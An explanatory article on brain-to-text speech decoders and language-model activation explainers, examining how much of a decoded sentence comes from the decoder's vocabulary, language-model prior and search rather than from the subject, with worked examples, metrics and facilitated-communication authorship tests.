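# How much of a decoded thought comes from the decoder: brain-to-text systems and explanations of AI models

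## How recordings and activations are turned into words

Brain-to-text systems record a person's brain activity and turn it into written sentences. Researchers develop them mainly for people who have lost their speech to a stroke or to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Other researchers have built comparable tools for language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. These tools take the numbers a model computes while it processes text and label them or describe them in ordinary English. Both kinds of tool raise the question of how much of the output comes from the tool itself, rather than from the brain or model its makers attribute it to.

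Some of a decoded thought nearly always comes from the decoder. A brain recording is noisy and incomplete, so the system fills the gaps with what it has learned about language from other people's writing. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) lists the attribution of "who said what" among the problems that language models have brought to the field.

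The *subject* is the person or AI model whose internal state someone is trying to read. The *decoder* is the whole system that turns a record of that state into words, including the list of words it can print, its model of the language and the procedure that picks the final sentence. (Engineers often keep the word "decoder" for the later stages alone.)

### One sentence through a decoder

Suppose a woman with ALS tries to say "They're happy". Nobody can make out the words, but the part of her cortex that controls the lips, tongue and larynx is still active when she tries, and surgeons have placed electrodes in it. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) described a system for such a person, and several later groups have kept its main stages.

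Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, sampled the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second. Their software then cut the signal into bins of 10 or 20 milliseconds and computed two numbers, which engineers call features, per electrode for each bin. One is how many times the voltage crossed a threshold, which approximates how often nearby neurons fired, and the other is the signal's power. With 256 electrodes, that makes 512 features per bin. The software also subtracted each electrode's average, because firing rates drift during a session.

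A neural network converts the features into probabilities over phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. The network that Willett and colleagues trained produced a new set every 80 milliseconds. *LightBeam* (Feghhi, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an open-source program for the later stages, works with 41 options: 39 phonemes, a space between words, and a "blank". The blank is part of connectionist temporal classification, a training method that needs the right sounds in the right order but not their timings. This method is used because nobody knows exactly when a person who cannot speak intelligibly attempted each sound.

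"They're happy" has seven phonemes. At the P in "happy", the network might give P a probability of 60% and B 30%, since the mouth makes the two sounds in much the same way. Willett and colleagues found that their network tended to confuse such sounds. This stage therefore produces a range of possible phonemes, each with a probability. Those probabilities may partly reflect patterns in English, because the network learned from English sentences and can pick up which sounds tend to follow which.

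The decoder next matches the sounds to words in its *vocabulary*, the set of outputs it can produce, which includes a pronunciation for each word. In *LightBeam*, the program gives a score of minus infinity to any string of sounds that cannot begin or continue a word on the list, and discards it. This removes errors such as "habby", but it also removes any surname missing from the list, however clearly the subject attempted it. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024), the decoder had a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but the participant still had to spell out some proper nouns letter by letter with an eye tracker.

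A language model then scores the remaining word sequences. The simpler kind, an n-gram model, estimates the probability of a word from the few words before it, using counts from a large body of text. The one in *LightBeam* was built from 8.6 billion words. A large language model estimates the same probability from the whole sentence up to that word. In both cases, the scores express the decoder's *prior*, the probability it assigns to each output before it receives any signal.

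The last stage is a search. There are too many possible sentences to score them all, so the program keeps a limited number of partial sentences as candidates. At each time step it extends every candidate with every permitted sound, adds the network's score for that sound to the candidate's running total, and drops the candidates whose totals are too far below the best. At each word boundary it adds the language model's score, multiplied by a weight the engineers choose. In *LightBeam*, a large language model also rescores the remaining candidates about once a second.

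"They're" shows why the program has to keep several candidates. "There" sounds the same and is more common, so a program that chose a spelling at the end of the first word would print "There happy". *LightBeam* keeps both spellings until "happy" arrives, and then the language model favors "They're". The seven sounds came from the subject, but the decoder chose "They're" over "There". The choice was correct, since she did mean "They're", but the program would have made the same choice from the same sounds whatever she meant.

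Some systems add one more step. Feghhi and colleagues run ten versions of their network on the same recording to get ten candidate sentences. A large language model then writes the final sentence from these candidates, without receiving the neural data.

Different kinds of decoder output look alike on a screen. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, that a printed sentence may be a word-for-word transcription, a pick from a short list of candidates, or a reconstruction of the general meaning.

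### What each recording method measures

Microelectrode arrays give the most direct access to individual neurons. In the study by Card and colleagues, each array was a square 3.2 millimetres on a side with 64 recording sites, and surgeons inserted it 1.5 millimetres into the cortex. Each site records one neuron or a few, and four such arrays cover only about 41 square millimetres. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses a sheet of electrodes that lies on the surface of the cortex. It covers a larger area, but each electrode records the combined activity of many neurons.

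The remaining methods need no surgery. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage on the scalp, after brain tissue, skull and skin have weakened and blurred it. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields produced by the same electrical currents in the brain. The skull and scalp hardly distort these fields, so MEG locates activity somewhat better, though it largely misses currents that point straight out of the head. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, which changes when fresh blood flows to active neurons, rather than electrical activity.

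The table gives typical scales. The microelectrode figures come from Card and colleagues and Kunz and colleagues, and the others come from a 2026 review, *Linguistics and human brain*.

| Method | What it measures | Scale in time | Scale in space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microelectrode array (in the cortex) | Firing of one or a few neurons per site | 10–20 ms bins, from 30,000 samples a second | Sites about 0.05 mm across, within a 3.2 mm square |
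| ECoG (on the cortex) | Electrical activity of local populations | Under a millisecond | Millimetres |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Milliseconds | Under a centimetre |
| EEG | Voltage on the scalp | Milliseconds | Centimetres |
| fMRI | Blood oxygenation | Seconds | Millimetres |

Such figures slightly overstate the instruments' precision. Yang and colleagues warn that the spacing of MEG sensors is not the accuracy with which MEG can locate a source, and that the interval between fMRI images (two seconds in one well-known language study) is not the duration of the response. The blood response is much slower, typically peaking six to eight seconds after the neurons fire, according to *Linguistics and human brain*. At a conversational 160 words a minute, a listener hears 16 to 21 words in that time. An fMRI decoder therefore cannot follow separate speech sounds, so its designers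 aim at the gist of a passage.

A recording can also contain signals from outside the brain. Eye movements and facial muscles produce voltages that reach EEG electrodes, and when a person speaks aloud, the vibration of the voice can leak into implanted ones. A decoder that used such a leak would be relying on a real signal from the subject, but not on brain activity. Card and colleagues checked for such contamination and found none. Of 22 selected reports in which people spoke or audibly tried to, Yang and colleagues counted ten that described such a check.

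### Attempted, inner and perceived speech

To judge a decoded sentence, researchers need the true one, and whether they can get it depends on what the subject was doing.

In attempted speech, the subject tries to speak, whether or not any movement or sound results. Experiments usually show a sentence on a screen and ask the subject to say it, so the intended sentence is known in advance. In free conversation, the intended sentence is harder to establish. The participant in the study by Card and colleagues produced 1,189 sentences of his own in the early sessions, and the team could confirm what he had meant for 925 of them (77.8%). They did this by asking him, considering the context, and examining the phoneme probabilities that the decoder had computed. The last method is a little circular, because it uses part of the decoder's output to judge what the decoder should have printed. In one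 session the team avoided this problem by checking all 43 sentences with him.

Inner speech is speech that a person imagines without trying to produce it. Some people rehearse the movements of speaking, others imagine the sound of a voice, and experiments may ask for either. An onlooker cannot tell inner speech from a fully paralysed person's silent attempt to speak, because neither is visible. The difference is whether the person is trying to produce speech, and Kunz and colleagues found a signal in motor cortex that separates the two.

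When experimenters supply the sentence to be imagined, they can score the decoder's output against it, but they cannot hear whether subjects complied or when subjects imagined each word. With unprompted thought, they have no known sentence to compare with. Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think about, for example, a favourite film quotation, and ran a decoder on the recordings. Most of the output was gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. They chose not to publish the phrases because they could not tell whether these represented what the participants had been thinking. A 2023 fMRI study that Yang and colleagues describe took an intermediate approach. Subjects imagined telling a story, and the researchers compared the decoder's output with a separately recorded account of it. This comparison provides a check on the meaning, but hardly on the wording.

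Perceived speech is language that the subject hears or reads. Much non-invasive work uses it because the experimenter knows every word and when it arrived, and can collect many hours of data from healthy volunteers. But the experimenter also chooses the words, so a decoder that recovers a story from a listener's brain may not succeed on sentences that the listener makes up. Yang and colleagues set a stricter condition for any claim to decode self-generated expression. The user must choose content that the decoder has no access to, and there must be some way to check the output against the intended message.

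### Counting the errors

Where the true sentence is available, the usual score is the word error rate (WER). It counts the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) needed to turn the decoded sentence into the true one, and divides by the number of words in the true sentence (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The character error rate and the phoneme error rate (PER) apply the formula for word error rate (WER) to letters and speech sounds. Lower is better, and the rate can exceed 100% if a decoder inserts many extra words. *Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24* (2024) reports on a public competition that ranked entrants by WER on 1,200 sentences the organisers had kept private.

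If the decoder outputs "There happy" for the earlier example, "They're happy", one of the two words is wrong, so the WER is 50%. Two of the thirteen characters (counting the apostrophe and the space) are missing, so the character error rate is 15%. The two phrases sound the same, so the PER is zero.

Now suppose that the network outputs a B where the subject attempted a P, and the later stages correct "habby" to "happy". One phoneme in seven was wrong, so the PER is 14%, but the WER is zero. Research groups usually measure PER on the network's raw output and WER on the finished sentence, after the language model has been applied. WER alone therefore can't show how much the language model contributed, because a correct word counts the same whether the network decoded it from the signal or the language model supplied it.

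### Activations and the programs that read them

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model represents every token by a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. For a text x, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) writes the activations at layer ℓ as a table with one row per token and d columns, where d is the length of each list and is in the thousands in current models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a company announcement about the Claude models, compares activations with neural activity in the human brain on the grounds that both encode thoughts and both are hard to decode. Activations are hard to decode whether or not "thoughts" is the right word for what a model has.

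A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict one chosen property from activations, such as whether a text is in French. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses the term for a freshly fitted linear decoder. A *verbalizer* is a language model that describes activations in ordinary language, or answers questions about them, as the models in *Activation Oracles* (2025) do. The activation enters the verbalizer much as a word would. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give the verbalizer a fixed prompt containing one placeholder token, replace the numbers that represent that token with the activation, and let the model write.

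In both fields, a trained decoder produces the words that people attribute to an internal state. A probe's vocabulary may be as small as "yes" and "no". A verbalizer also has a strong prior, because it is a language model and can write a fluent paragraph about anything.

Researchers can copy an activation exactly and completely, and they can run the same text through the model again with one word changed, which no electrode array permits. But as in the brain experiments, they can check only some of the decoded claims against a known text. If a verbalizer describes the text that the model has just processed, researchers can compare the description with that text, as they can when a listener has been played a story. They have no transcript to check when it claims that the model suspects a test or is planning a rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the model's underlying beliefs are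 unobservable in such cases, which is roughly the problem Kunz and colleagues had with the film quotations.

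## How vocabulary and prior shape a decoded sentence

The stages from phoneme probabilities to final search carry out a single calculation. Hannun, Jurafsky and colleagues (2014), in *First-Pass Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition using Bi-Directional Recurrent DNNs*, set it out for speech recognition, where the signal is a sound recording. Metzger, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, applied it to brain recordings from a paralysed man who spelled out sentences. Of all the sentences s that the decoder can produce, it prints the one with the highest value of

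p(s | X) × p_LM(s)^α × |s|^β

Here X is the recorded signal, and p(s | X) is the probability that the neural network assigns to the sentence on the basis of that signal. p_LM(s) is the prior, here the language model's probability for the same sentence. |s| is the number of words in the sentence. (Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the running totals described earlier.)

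The length factor offsets the prior's bias towards short sentences. A language model computes a sentence's probability by multiplying one probability per word, so every extra word lowers the result. A positive β gives longer candidates a larger bonus. At β = 1, for example, an eight-word candidate gets twice the bonus of a four-word one.

α sets the weight of the prior. At α = 0 the language model has no influence, and its preferences count for more as α rises. Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine a prior with evidence, has no such setting. It multiplies the prior by the probability of the signal given the sentence, and both enter at full strength. But the network computes the probability of the sentence given the signal, and that already includes whatever the network picked up about English from its training sentences. Multiplying it by the language model's full probability counts some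 of that knowledge twice. Hannun and colleagues said only that an n-gram prior at full strength was "too constraining", and they reduced its weight. Metzger and colleagues did the same. The best value can also lie above 1. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, combined MEG recordings with several different priors, and their tuning procedure chose 2.7 for one and 0.5 for another.

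Engineers choose the weight α by running the decoder with a range of values on sentences held back from training and keeping the value that gives the fewest errors. The best value depends on the network and the language model. *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring* (2026), a comparison of language models for the last stage of a speech decoder, therefore tested them both with the published settings and with the weight retuned.

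The best weighting also depends on how good the signal is. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 13 trained musicians who listened to or imagined two short poems. Using the signal alone, the decoder picked the right word 14% of the time for listened speech and 7% for imagined speech. The researchers then shifted weight in steps from the signal to the language model, and the best setting for imagined speech gave the language model more weight than the best setting for listened speech. This is sensible, but it gives the language model the most influence over imagined speech, where experimenters have the fewest ways to check the output.

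### "Wire" or "water"

Suppose a subject tries to say one word and the search leaves only two candidates, "wire" and "water". The network gives odds of 4 to 1 for "wire". The language model gives odds of 50 to 1 for "water", because its training text contains many more requests for water. β makes no difference because both candidates are one word long.

At α = 1, the odds on "water" are 50 / 4, or 12.5 to 1, so the decoder prints "water" and gives it a probability of 0.93. At α = 0.3, the language model's factor of 50 shrinks to 50^0.3, or about 3.2. The signal's factor of 4 is now larger, so the decoder prints "wire" and gives it a probability of 0.55. The output switches at an α of about 0.35, where 50^α equals 4. An engineer who moves α from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore changes the word the subject appears to have said, even though the brain activity is the same.

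Now suppose a cable comes loose and the network, receiving only noise, rates the two words as equally likely. The decoder prints "water" at any α above zero. At α = 1 it gives "water" a probability of 0.98, higher than the 0.93 it gave when a real signal pointed to "wire". Maghsoudi and colleagues found something similar in practice. One version of their decoder, trained only to match a language model's representations of the words, scored above chance on an input of all zeros because it defaulted to frequent words. Training on the sound of the speech as well appeared to prevent this.

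A vocabulary is an extreme kind of prior because it gives every unlisted word a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can outweigh. If "wire" is missing from the vocabulary, its prior stays at zero when raised to any positive power, so the decoder would still print "water" even if the network scored "wire" a million times higher. Hannun and colleagues implement a vocabulary this way, as a language model that gives 1 to every listed word and 0 to everything else.

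### Accuracy and signal dependence

The decoder that prints "water" scores very well by the usual measure. Suppose that people in this situation really mean "water" 50 times in 51, and that the network picks the right word 80% of the time, whichever word it is. Out of 510 requests, 500 are for water and 10 are for wire. At α = 1 the decoder prints "water" all 510 times, because the prior outweighs the network even when the network picks "wire". It therefore gets the 500 requests for water right and the 10 for wire wrong. A decoder that always printed the network's choice would get 400 of the requests for water and 8 of the requests for wire right.

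| | Decoder at α = 1 | Signal alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct words out of 510 | 500 (98%) | 408 (80%) |
| Requests for wire printed correctly | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Information transfer rate, per word | 0.86 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Mutual information, per word | 0 bits | 0.02 bits |

Mutual information is the average amount by which the printed word reduces a reader's uncertainty about the word the speaker meant. Someone who knows how the α = 1 decoder works learns nothing from its output, because it prints "water" whatever the speaker wanted. The signal alone provides 0.02 bits, while even a perfect decoder would provide only 0.14 bits per word, because nearly everyone wants water and there is little uncertainty to reduce.

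The information transfer rate is an older and widely used score for brain-computer interfaces. Researchers calculate it from the accuracy and the number of options, assuming that all options are equally likely. Here it ranks the two decoders in the wrong order. *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models* (Speier, Arnold and Pouratian, 2013) criticised this assumption and proposed measures that account for the real frequencies of letters. The simplest of these assumes that a decoder is equally accurate on every symbol, so it would still give the α = 1 decoder about 0.1 bits.

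The choice of score also affects how people build decoders. Speier and colleagues re-tuned an EEG speller, in which the user watches a grid of flashing characters and the program selects one when its probability passes a threshold. Tuning for accuracy gave an average threshold of 0.98, and tuning for the most detailed of their own measures gave 0.49. By that measure, the speller conveyed 13.1 bits a minute when tuned for accuracy and 17.1 when tuned for the measure itself. The comparison favours their measure, since they used it both to tune the speller and to judge the result, but the two thresholds are still very different.

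The α = 1 decoder has no *signal dependence*, the degree to which a decoder's output would change if the subject's internal state were different. Mutual information is one way to measure it. Signal dependence doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A decoder that printed "no" for every attempted "yes", and "yes" for every attempted "no", would always be wrong, even though its output would depend entirely on what the speaker tried to say.

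Fluency is also a poor guide to how much of a sentence came from the brain, because a language model can write good English from noise. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Are We Actually Decoding?* that neither fluent text nor a high score for similarity of meaning identifies the source of the information, since the final result combines brain evidence, priors, search and scoring method. The decoder's confidence doesn't identify the source either, as the case of the loose cable showed.

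Signal dependence is always relative to some alternative the speaker could have attempted. The α = 1 decoder prints the same word whether the speaker attempts "wire" or "water", but it might well have printed "blanket" if the speaker had attempted "blanket". So nobody can tell how much a printed word, even a correct one, depended on the speaker without knowing what the decoder would have printed if the speaker had meant something else. As a partial remedy, Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins (2013), in *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication*, recommended scoring the stage that interprets brain signals separately from the stage that enhances its output.

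### Limiting, ranking and filling in

A decoder limits what can appear in a sentence, ranks the remaining candidates, and fills in details that the signal leaves open.

Willett and colleagues tested the same participant with a vocabulary of 50 words and one of 125,000. The phoneme error rate was similar, at 21.4% with the small vocabulary and 19.7% with the large one, but the word error rate was 9.1% with the small vocabulary and 23.8% with the large one. The network was no better at identifying sounds in the 50-word test. It produced fewer word errors because the later stages had fewer wrong words to choose from, but the participant could say only the words on the list.

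The signal can also limit the output. In one of the tests by Maghsoudi and colleagues, the MEG signal determined ten candidate words for each position in the poem, and the language model could rank only those ten, so the output depended partly on the signal even with the ranking left entirely to the language model. Other decoders produce a point in a feature space rather than a word, and they can return only the meanings their features can express.

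Hannun and colleagues measured the effects of limiting and ranking separately, though for recorded speech rather than brain signals. Without any language model, their network got 35.8% of words wrong but only 10.0% of characters, so most of the output was nearly right but badly spelled. Restricting it to a 20,000-word vocabulary cut the word error rate to 24.4%, and adding a language model that scored pairs of words cut it to 14.1%. The two reductions were similar in size. A clear enough signal can overcome a poor ranking (in the "wire" example at α = 1, the network would have to favour "wire" by more than 50 to 1), but it can't produce a word outside the vocabulary.

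A decoder fills in details when the signal fits several versions equally well, as it did with "there" and "they're". Punctuation is another such detail, which Card and colleagues added automatically in later sessions, after decoding the words.

Some communication aids are designed to fill in what the user leaves out. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* describes SpeakFaster, a program that uses a large language model to expand the heavily abbreviated text people type. Two users with ALS, who typed with their eyes, entered text 29–60% faster than their baselines. They know that the program supplies most of the letters, and they choose the abbreviations themselves, whereas the user of a speech decoder can't choose which details the signal leaves for the decoder to fill in.

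### Names, negations and unusual requests

Names are difficult mainly because the decoder can only output words in its vocabulary, which is why the man in the study by Card and colleagues had to spell some of them out. Adding a rare surname to the vocabulary makes it possible to decode, but the language model will still give it a low probability, so the decoder may rank another word above it. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes screen controls designed with the same man over 22 months. These eventually included an on-screen keyboard, which bypasses the speech decoder and is useful for passwords and proper nouns.

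The vocabulary includes negations, but decoding them is risky because they involve so little sound. "I can swallow" and "I can't swallow" may differ by a single T. If the language model assigns the two similar probabilities, α hardly matters and the result depends on whether the network detected that one consonant. If it assigns one a higher probability, a weak signal may not be enough to produce the other. Both sentences are fluent, so a reader can't spot a mistake from the wording. The word error rate doesn't reflect how serious the mistake is either. Printing "can" for "can't" reverses the meaning, but in a twelve-word sentence it adds about 8 percentage points, the same as printing "a" for "the".

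Unusual requests depend on the ranking, as "wire" did. In Metzger and colleagues' study, the participant's own short answers, such as "summer time", were decoded slightly less accurately than the sentences he copied from a screen. The researchers suspected that the language models might not represent such fragments well.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger body of everyday speech, from nearly two years of home use by the man with the on-screen keyboard. When he read sentences aloud from a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of the words right. Of the 183,060 sentences he composed himself, it got 53.3% entirely right at the first attempt.

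Length and manner of speaking explain part of that gap. His own sentences averaged about 11 words, and he eventually mouthed them silently, a method that gave 96.5% word accuracy on prompted sentences. At that rate, about 68% of 11-word sentences would have no errors if errors were independent. He also rated the output strictly and would not mark a sentence "correct" if it had even a wrong plural. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues list fatigue, speaking speed and topic among the other influences. Another may be that the language model fits his conversation less well than it fits the test sentences, but that effect cannot be isolated from these figures.

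The published examples show how hard such errors are to spot. The participant rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct, so some of it was wrong, but nothing in the sentence shows which part.

### When a strong prior is justified

The case for priors is that they correct more errors than they cause and that human listeners also depend on them. Before the man in the study by Card and colleagues used the decoder, strangers could not understand him, but listeners familiar with his speech could understand about seven words a minute correctly. They presumably knew how he pronounced things and what he was likely to say. Decoders benefit from priors in a similar way. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, a language model that scored sequences of three items raised the accuracy of decoded Mandarin characters from 61.5%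 to 73.1%.

The decoder that prints "water" is also defensible. Printing the network's choice would give the right word to 8 people who want "wire" and the wrong word to 100 who want "water". If the 50 to 1 ratio of "water" to "wire" is right for these speakers, no other rule makes fewer errors with the same signal.

But the language model learned its 50-to-1 odds from other people's writing. An electrician at work might ask for wire as often as water. The α = 1 decoder would then be right half the time, while the signal alone would still be right 80% of the time. Tuning α on held-out sentences prevents this only if those sentences resemble what the speaker wants to say.

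The defence also treats all errors as equally bad. When the network favours "wire", the odds are 12.5 to 1 that the person wants water, so printing "wire" makes sense only if missing a request for wire is more than 12.5 times as bad as missing a request for water. That is unlikely for wire, but it could easily be true of a rare medical complaint that sounds like a common remark.

All of this concerns getting messages across. Someone who treats the word a decoder prints as evidence of what one particular person meant needs more than a 98% success rate among speakers in general, because the α = 1 decoder would have achieved that rate without using input from any of them.

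### Confidence and shared control

The decoder's probabilities can preserve some information that its choice of word loses. At α = 1 it prints "water" whether the network favors "water" or "wire", but it gives "water" a probability of 0.995 in the first case and 0.93 in the second. A program could use the lower figure as a cue to ask "Did you say wire?" This works only if the probabilities are reasonably well *calibrated*, meaning that of all the words given a probability of 0.93, about 93% are correct.

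Current decoders often fail this test. *Probabilistic Co-Control in Brain-Computer Interfaces* examined neural networks trained with connectionist temporal classification, a method that doesn't need to be given the timing of each sound. The networks were systematically overconfident, even when they were wrong. The study attributes this to the training method, which relies on overconfident predictions to determine when each sound occurred. Handling timing and classification separately during training made the probabilities more reliable without reducing accuracy.

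Overconfidence also distorts the balance between network and language model. If the evidence favours "wire" by 4 to 1 but the network outputs 100 to 1, the decoder at α = 1 prints "wire", although "water" is still far more likely. Raising α can compensate on average, but the same α applies whether or not the network has good evidence. *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* reports that better-calibrated probabilities can substantially improve performance even when the network's first choice stays the same, because they give the language model useful alternatives.

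Zhang and Liu found that when the brain signal ranks the correct answer low, a decoder's confidence can be misleading in a way that calibration can't fix. Their decoder matched each three-second stretch of MEG to one of 1,464 audio clips, and a prior built from the preceding stretches raised its accuracy from 44% to 59%. They measured confidence as the leading candidate's margin over the runner-up after adding the prior. Over all predictions, a larger margin meant the decoder was more likely to be right. This also held for cases that the signal alone got wrong if it had ranked the correct clip second or third. The prior corrected 42% of those with the smallest margins and 84% of those with the largest. But when the signal had ranked the correct clip between 21st and 50th, the prior corrected 1.37% of the cases with the smallest margins and only 0.55% of those with the largest. In nearly half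 of the errors that remained after adding the prior, the signal had ranked the correct clip below 20th.

The "wire" example helps to explain the reversal. Suppose the subject meant "water" but the network wrongly favoured "wire" by 4 to 1. A prior that favours "water" by 50 to 1 then puts it ahead by only 12.5 to 1, because part of the prior's effect offsets the network's error. If the two leading candidates are instead both wrong and the network rates them equally, a prior of the same strength can put one ahead by the full 50 to 1.

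Recalibration makes confidence scores more realistic but doesn't change their order, so it cannot undo such a reversal. Zhang and Liu had more success when they kept the scores from the signal and the prior separate and let the decoder offer a shortlist or decline to answer. With the separate scores, it could answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 56.7% with the margin alone. In both cases, about 92% of its shortlists contained the correct clip. A decoder that stores only its combined score therefore loses some of the best evidence of when it is wrong.

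The user currently does much of the checking. In the interface that Peracha and colleagues describe, the man rates each sentence and can then choose another candidate sentence, ask for alternatives to a single word, or type the word himself. Of the sentences he successfully corrected, he fixed 91.2% word by word and 8.8% by picking another candidate, though picking was faster (18 seconds on average, compared with 46). When he typed a word by hand, 76% of the sentences ended up fully correct, compared with 65% for the other editing tools.

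A second language model suggests replacements for the word he selects. He chooses among them with his eyes, so a corrected sentence can depend on his intention even where the original brain signal was too weak to determine the word. But corrections take effort. In the home study by Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, he corrected 12.9% of his sentences and left another 26.1% as "mostly correct".

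## Tests that separate the subject's contribution from the decoder's

In the early 1990s, psychologists faced this problem with a human decoder. In *facilitated communication*, a facilitator holds the hand, wrist or arm of someone who speaks little or not at all while that person points to letters on a keyboard. People with diagnoses of severe intellectual disability appeared to type fluent sentences this way, and families and schools acted on them. *Controlled Studies*, a list of experiments published on a website critical of the method, includes a case in which typed allegations of sexual abuse kept a father from his son for six months. When researchers tested the son, his correct answers depended on what the facilitator knew.

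The facilitator was like a decoder, with a faint signal (the movements of a hand) and a strong prior (knowledge of spelling, grammar and often the expected answer).

In *An experimental assessment of facilitated communication* (1993), Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues tested the 12 most competent typists in an institutional autism programme, together with nine facilitators. The typists had to name pictures of familiar objects. In some trials, only the typist saw a picture, and typed with or without help. In others, the typist and the facilitator each saw a picture hidden from the other, and the two pictures could be the same or different.

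The typists could not do the task without help. With help, pairs named pictures correctly when both people had the same one. When the pictures differed, the only answers that matched either picture named the facilitator's. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, an article on the same critical website, counts 180 trials with no clear correct answer to the typist's own card, apparently excluding the trials with matching pictures. It also reports that the facilitators believed firmly in the method and were devastated by the results.

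Only the trials with different pictures could identify the source of an answer, because each person's picture led to a different word. When the pictures matched, a correct answer could have come from either person. Any decoder can be tested the same way, by giving it and the subject different information and checking whose information appears in the output.

Defenders of the method replied that tests made people anxious, or that autistic people have trouble finding an exact word on command. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, designed their experiment to address these objections. They tested all 11 children who used the method in two Finnish schools, in familiar rooms, with the school's speech therapist in charge, and they accepted approximate answers. When the children looked at familiar objects, 83% of their answers were right if the facilitators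 could also see the objects, and 2% were right if the facilitators closed their eyes. Across all tasks, the children typed 81 correct answers out of 100 when the facilitator knew the answer and 3 out of 190 when the facilitator did not.

In a reading task, the researchers gave the child and the facilitator different words, and the facilitator's word appeared in 35 of 72 answers. In another task, one boy saw a picture of a sleeping rabbit while the facilitator had only the cue "sleeps". His typed answer was "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night", which included the facilitator's cue and invented details but didn't mention the rabbit. Anxiety or trouble with words cannot explain why an answer contains something that only the facilitator had seen. One girl typed nonsense with help, although she could name the same pictures aloud and type the words correctly by herself.

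A systematic review, *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), considered only experiments that tested who wrote the messages, and found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". In one experiment on the *Controlled Studies* list, however, two of eight people appeared to pass on some messages, though the researchers had not excluded other explanations. Later papers defend the method with other kinds of evidence. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* is a case report that uses measurements of movement, and *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* uses writing style. But the facilitated person's hand could influence the timing, spelling or style of a message without determining its content.

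Facilitators were usually sincere. *Controlled Studies* summarises a 2003 experiment in which students acted as facilitators for partners who, without the students' knowledge, had not heard the questions. The students still answered easy questions well above chance, and they credited their partners with much of the influence on the answers. A decoder's own account of where its words came from is therefore poor evidence.

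### Removing the signal

Engineers can remove or swap the subject's signal while leaving the rest of the decoder unchanged. The simplest test is prior-only decoding, which runs the vocabulary, language model and search without any recording. This gives the *prior-only baseline*, the score a decoder reaches with no usable signal from the subject. *HDND* (2026), a study of word decoding, uses a crude version that always ranks the ten most frequent training words highest.

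Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) ran several such tests on one decoder in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*. Their subject had listened to about 80 hours of speech during MEG recording. They took recordings of single words from sessions kept out of training and assembled them into 100 short sentences that a patient might need, with five recordings of every word. The decoder had a vocabulary of 92 words and knew how many words each sentence contained.

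| What the decoder used | Word error rate |
| --- | --- |
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| Brain recordings alone | 74.3% |
| Brain recordings and language model | 36.6% |
| Shuffled brain recordings and language model | 88.3% |
| Noise and language model | 97.1% |

The prior-only baseline here has an error rate of 73.8%. Adding the recordings to the language model halved the errors, as did adding the language model to the recordings. Measured from 100% error, the language model alone removes 26.2 points, the recordings alone remove 25.7, and the two together remove 63.4. That is 11.5 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and there is no principled way to credit those points to one or the other. So even for a decoder tested this thoroughly, no single percentage describes how much of the text came from the brain.

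A prior-only run is a fair comparison only if it keeps everything the decoder had except the signal. In this case, that included the number of words and a prompt describing the patient's situation. With a generic prompt, the full decoder's error rose from 36.6% to 55.2%. Some tests also use *teacher forcing*, which gives a text generator the true preceding words while it predicts the next one. A prior-only run without those words would overstate the signal's contribution.

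Running the language model alone also does not measure the prior that the neural network has learned. Setting the whole input to zero can expose this prior, because the network then produces its default output. The MEG decoder that Maghsoudi and colleagues tested scored above chance with all-zero input. What zeros represent depends on the system. If the software subtracts each sensor's average, zeros represent average activity, a fairly ordinary input. Otherwise, they may resemble the signal from a dead sensor, which was absent from the network's training data.

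### Why failing on noise is weak evidence

Another test replaces the recording with random numbers, often matched to its average and spread. A decoder that scores as well on this noise as on real recordings can get that score without information from the recordings. *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025) found that many published models scored as well or better on noise.

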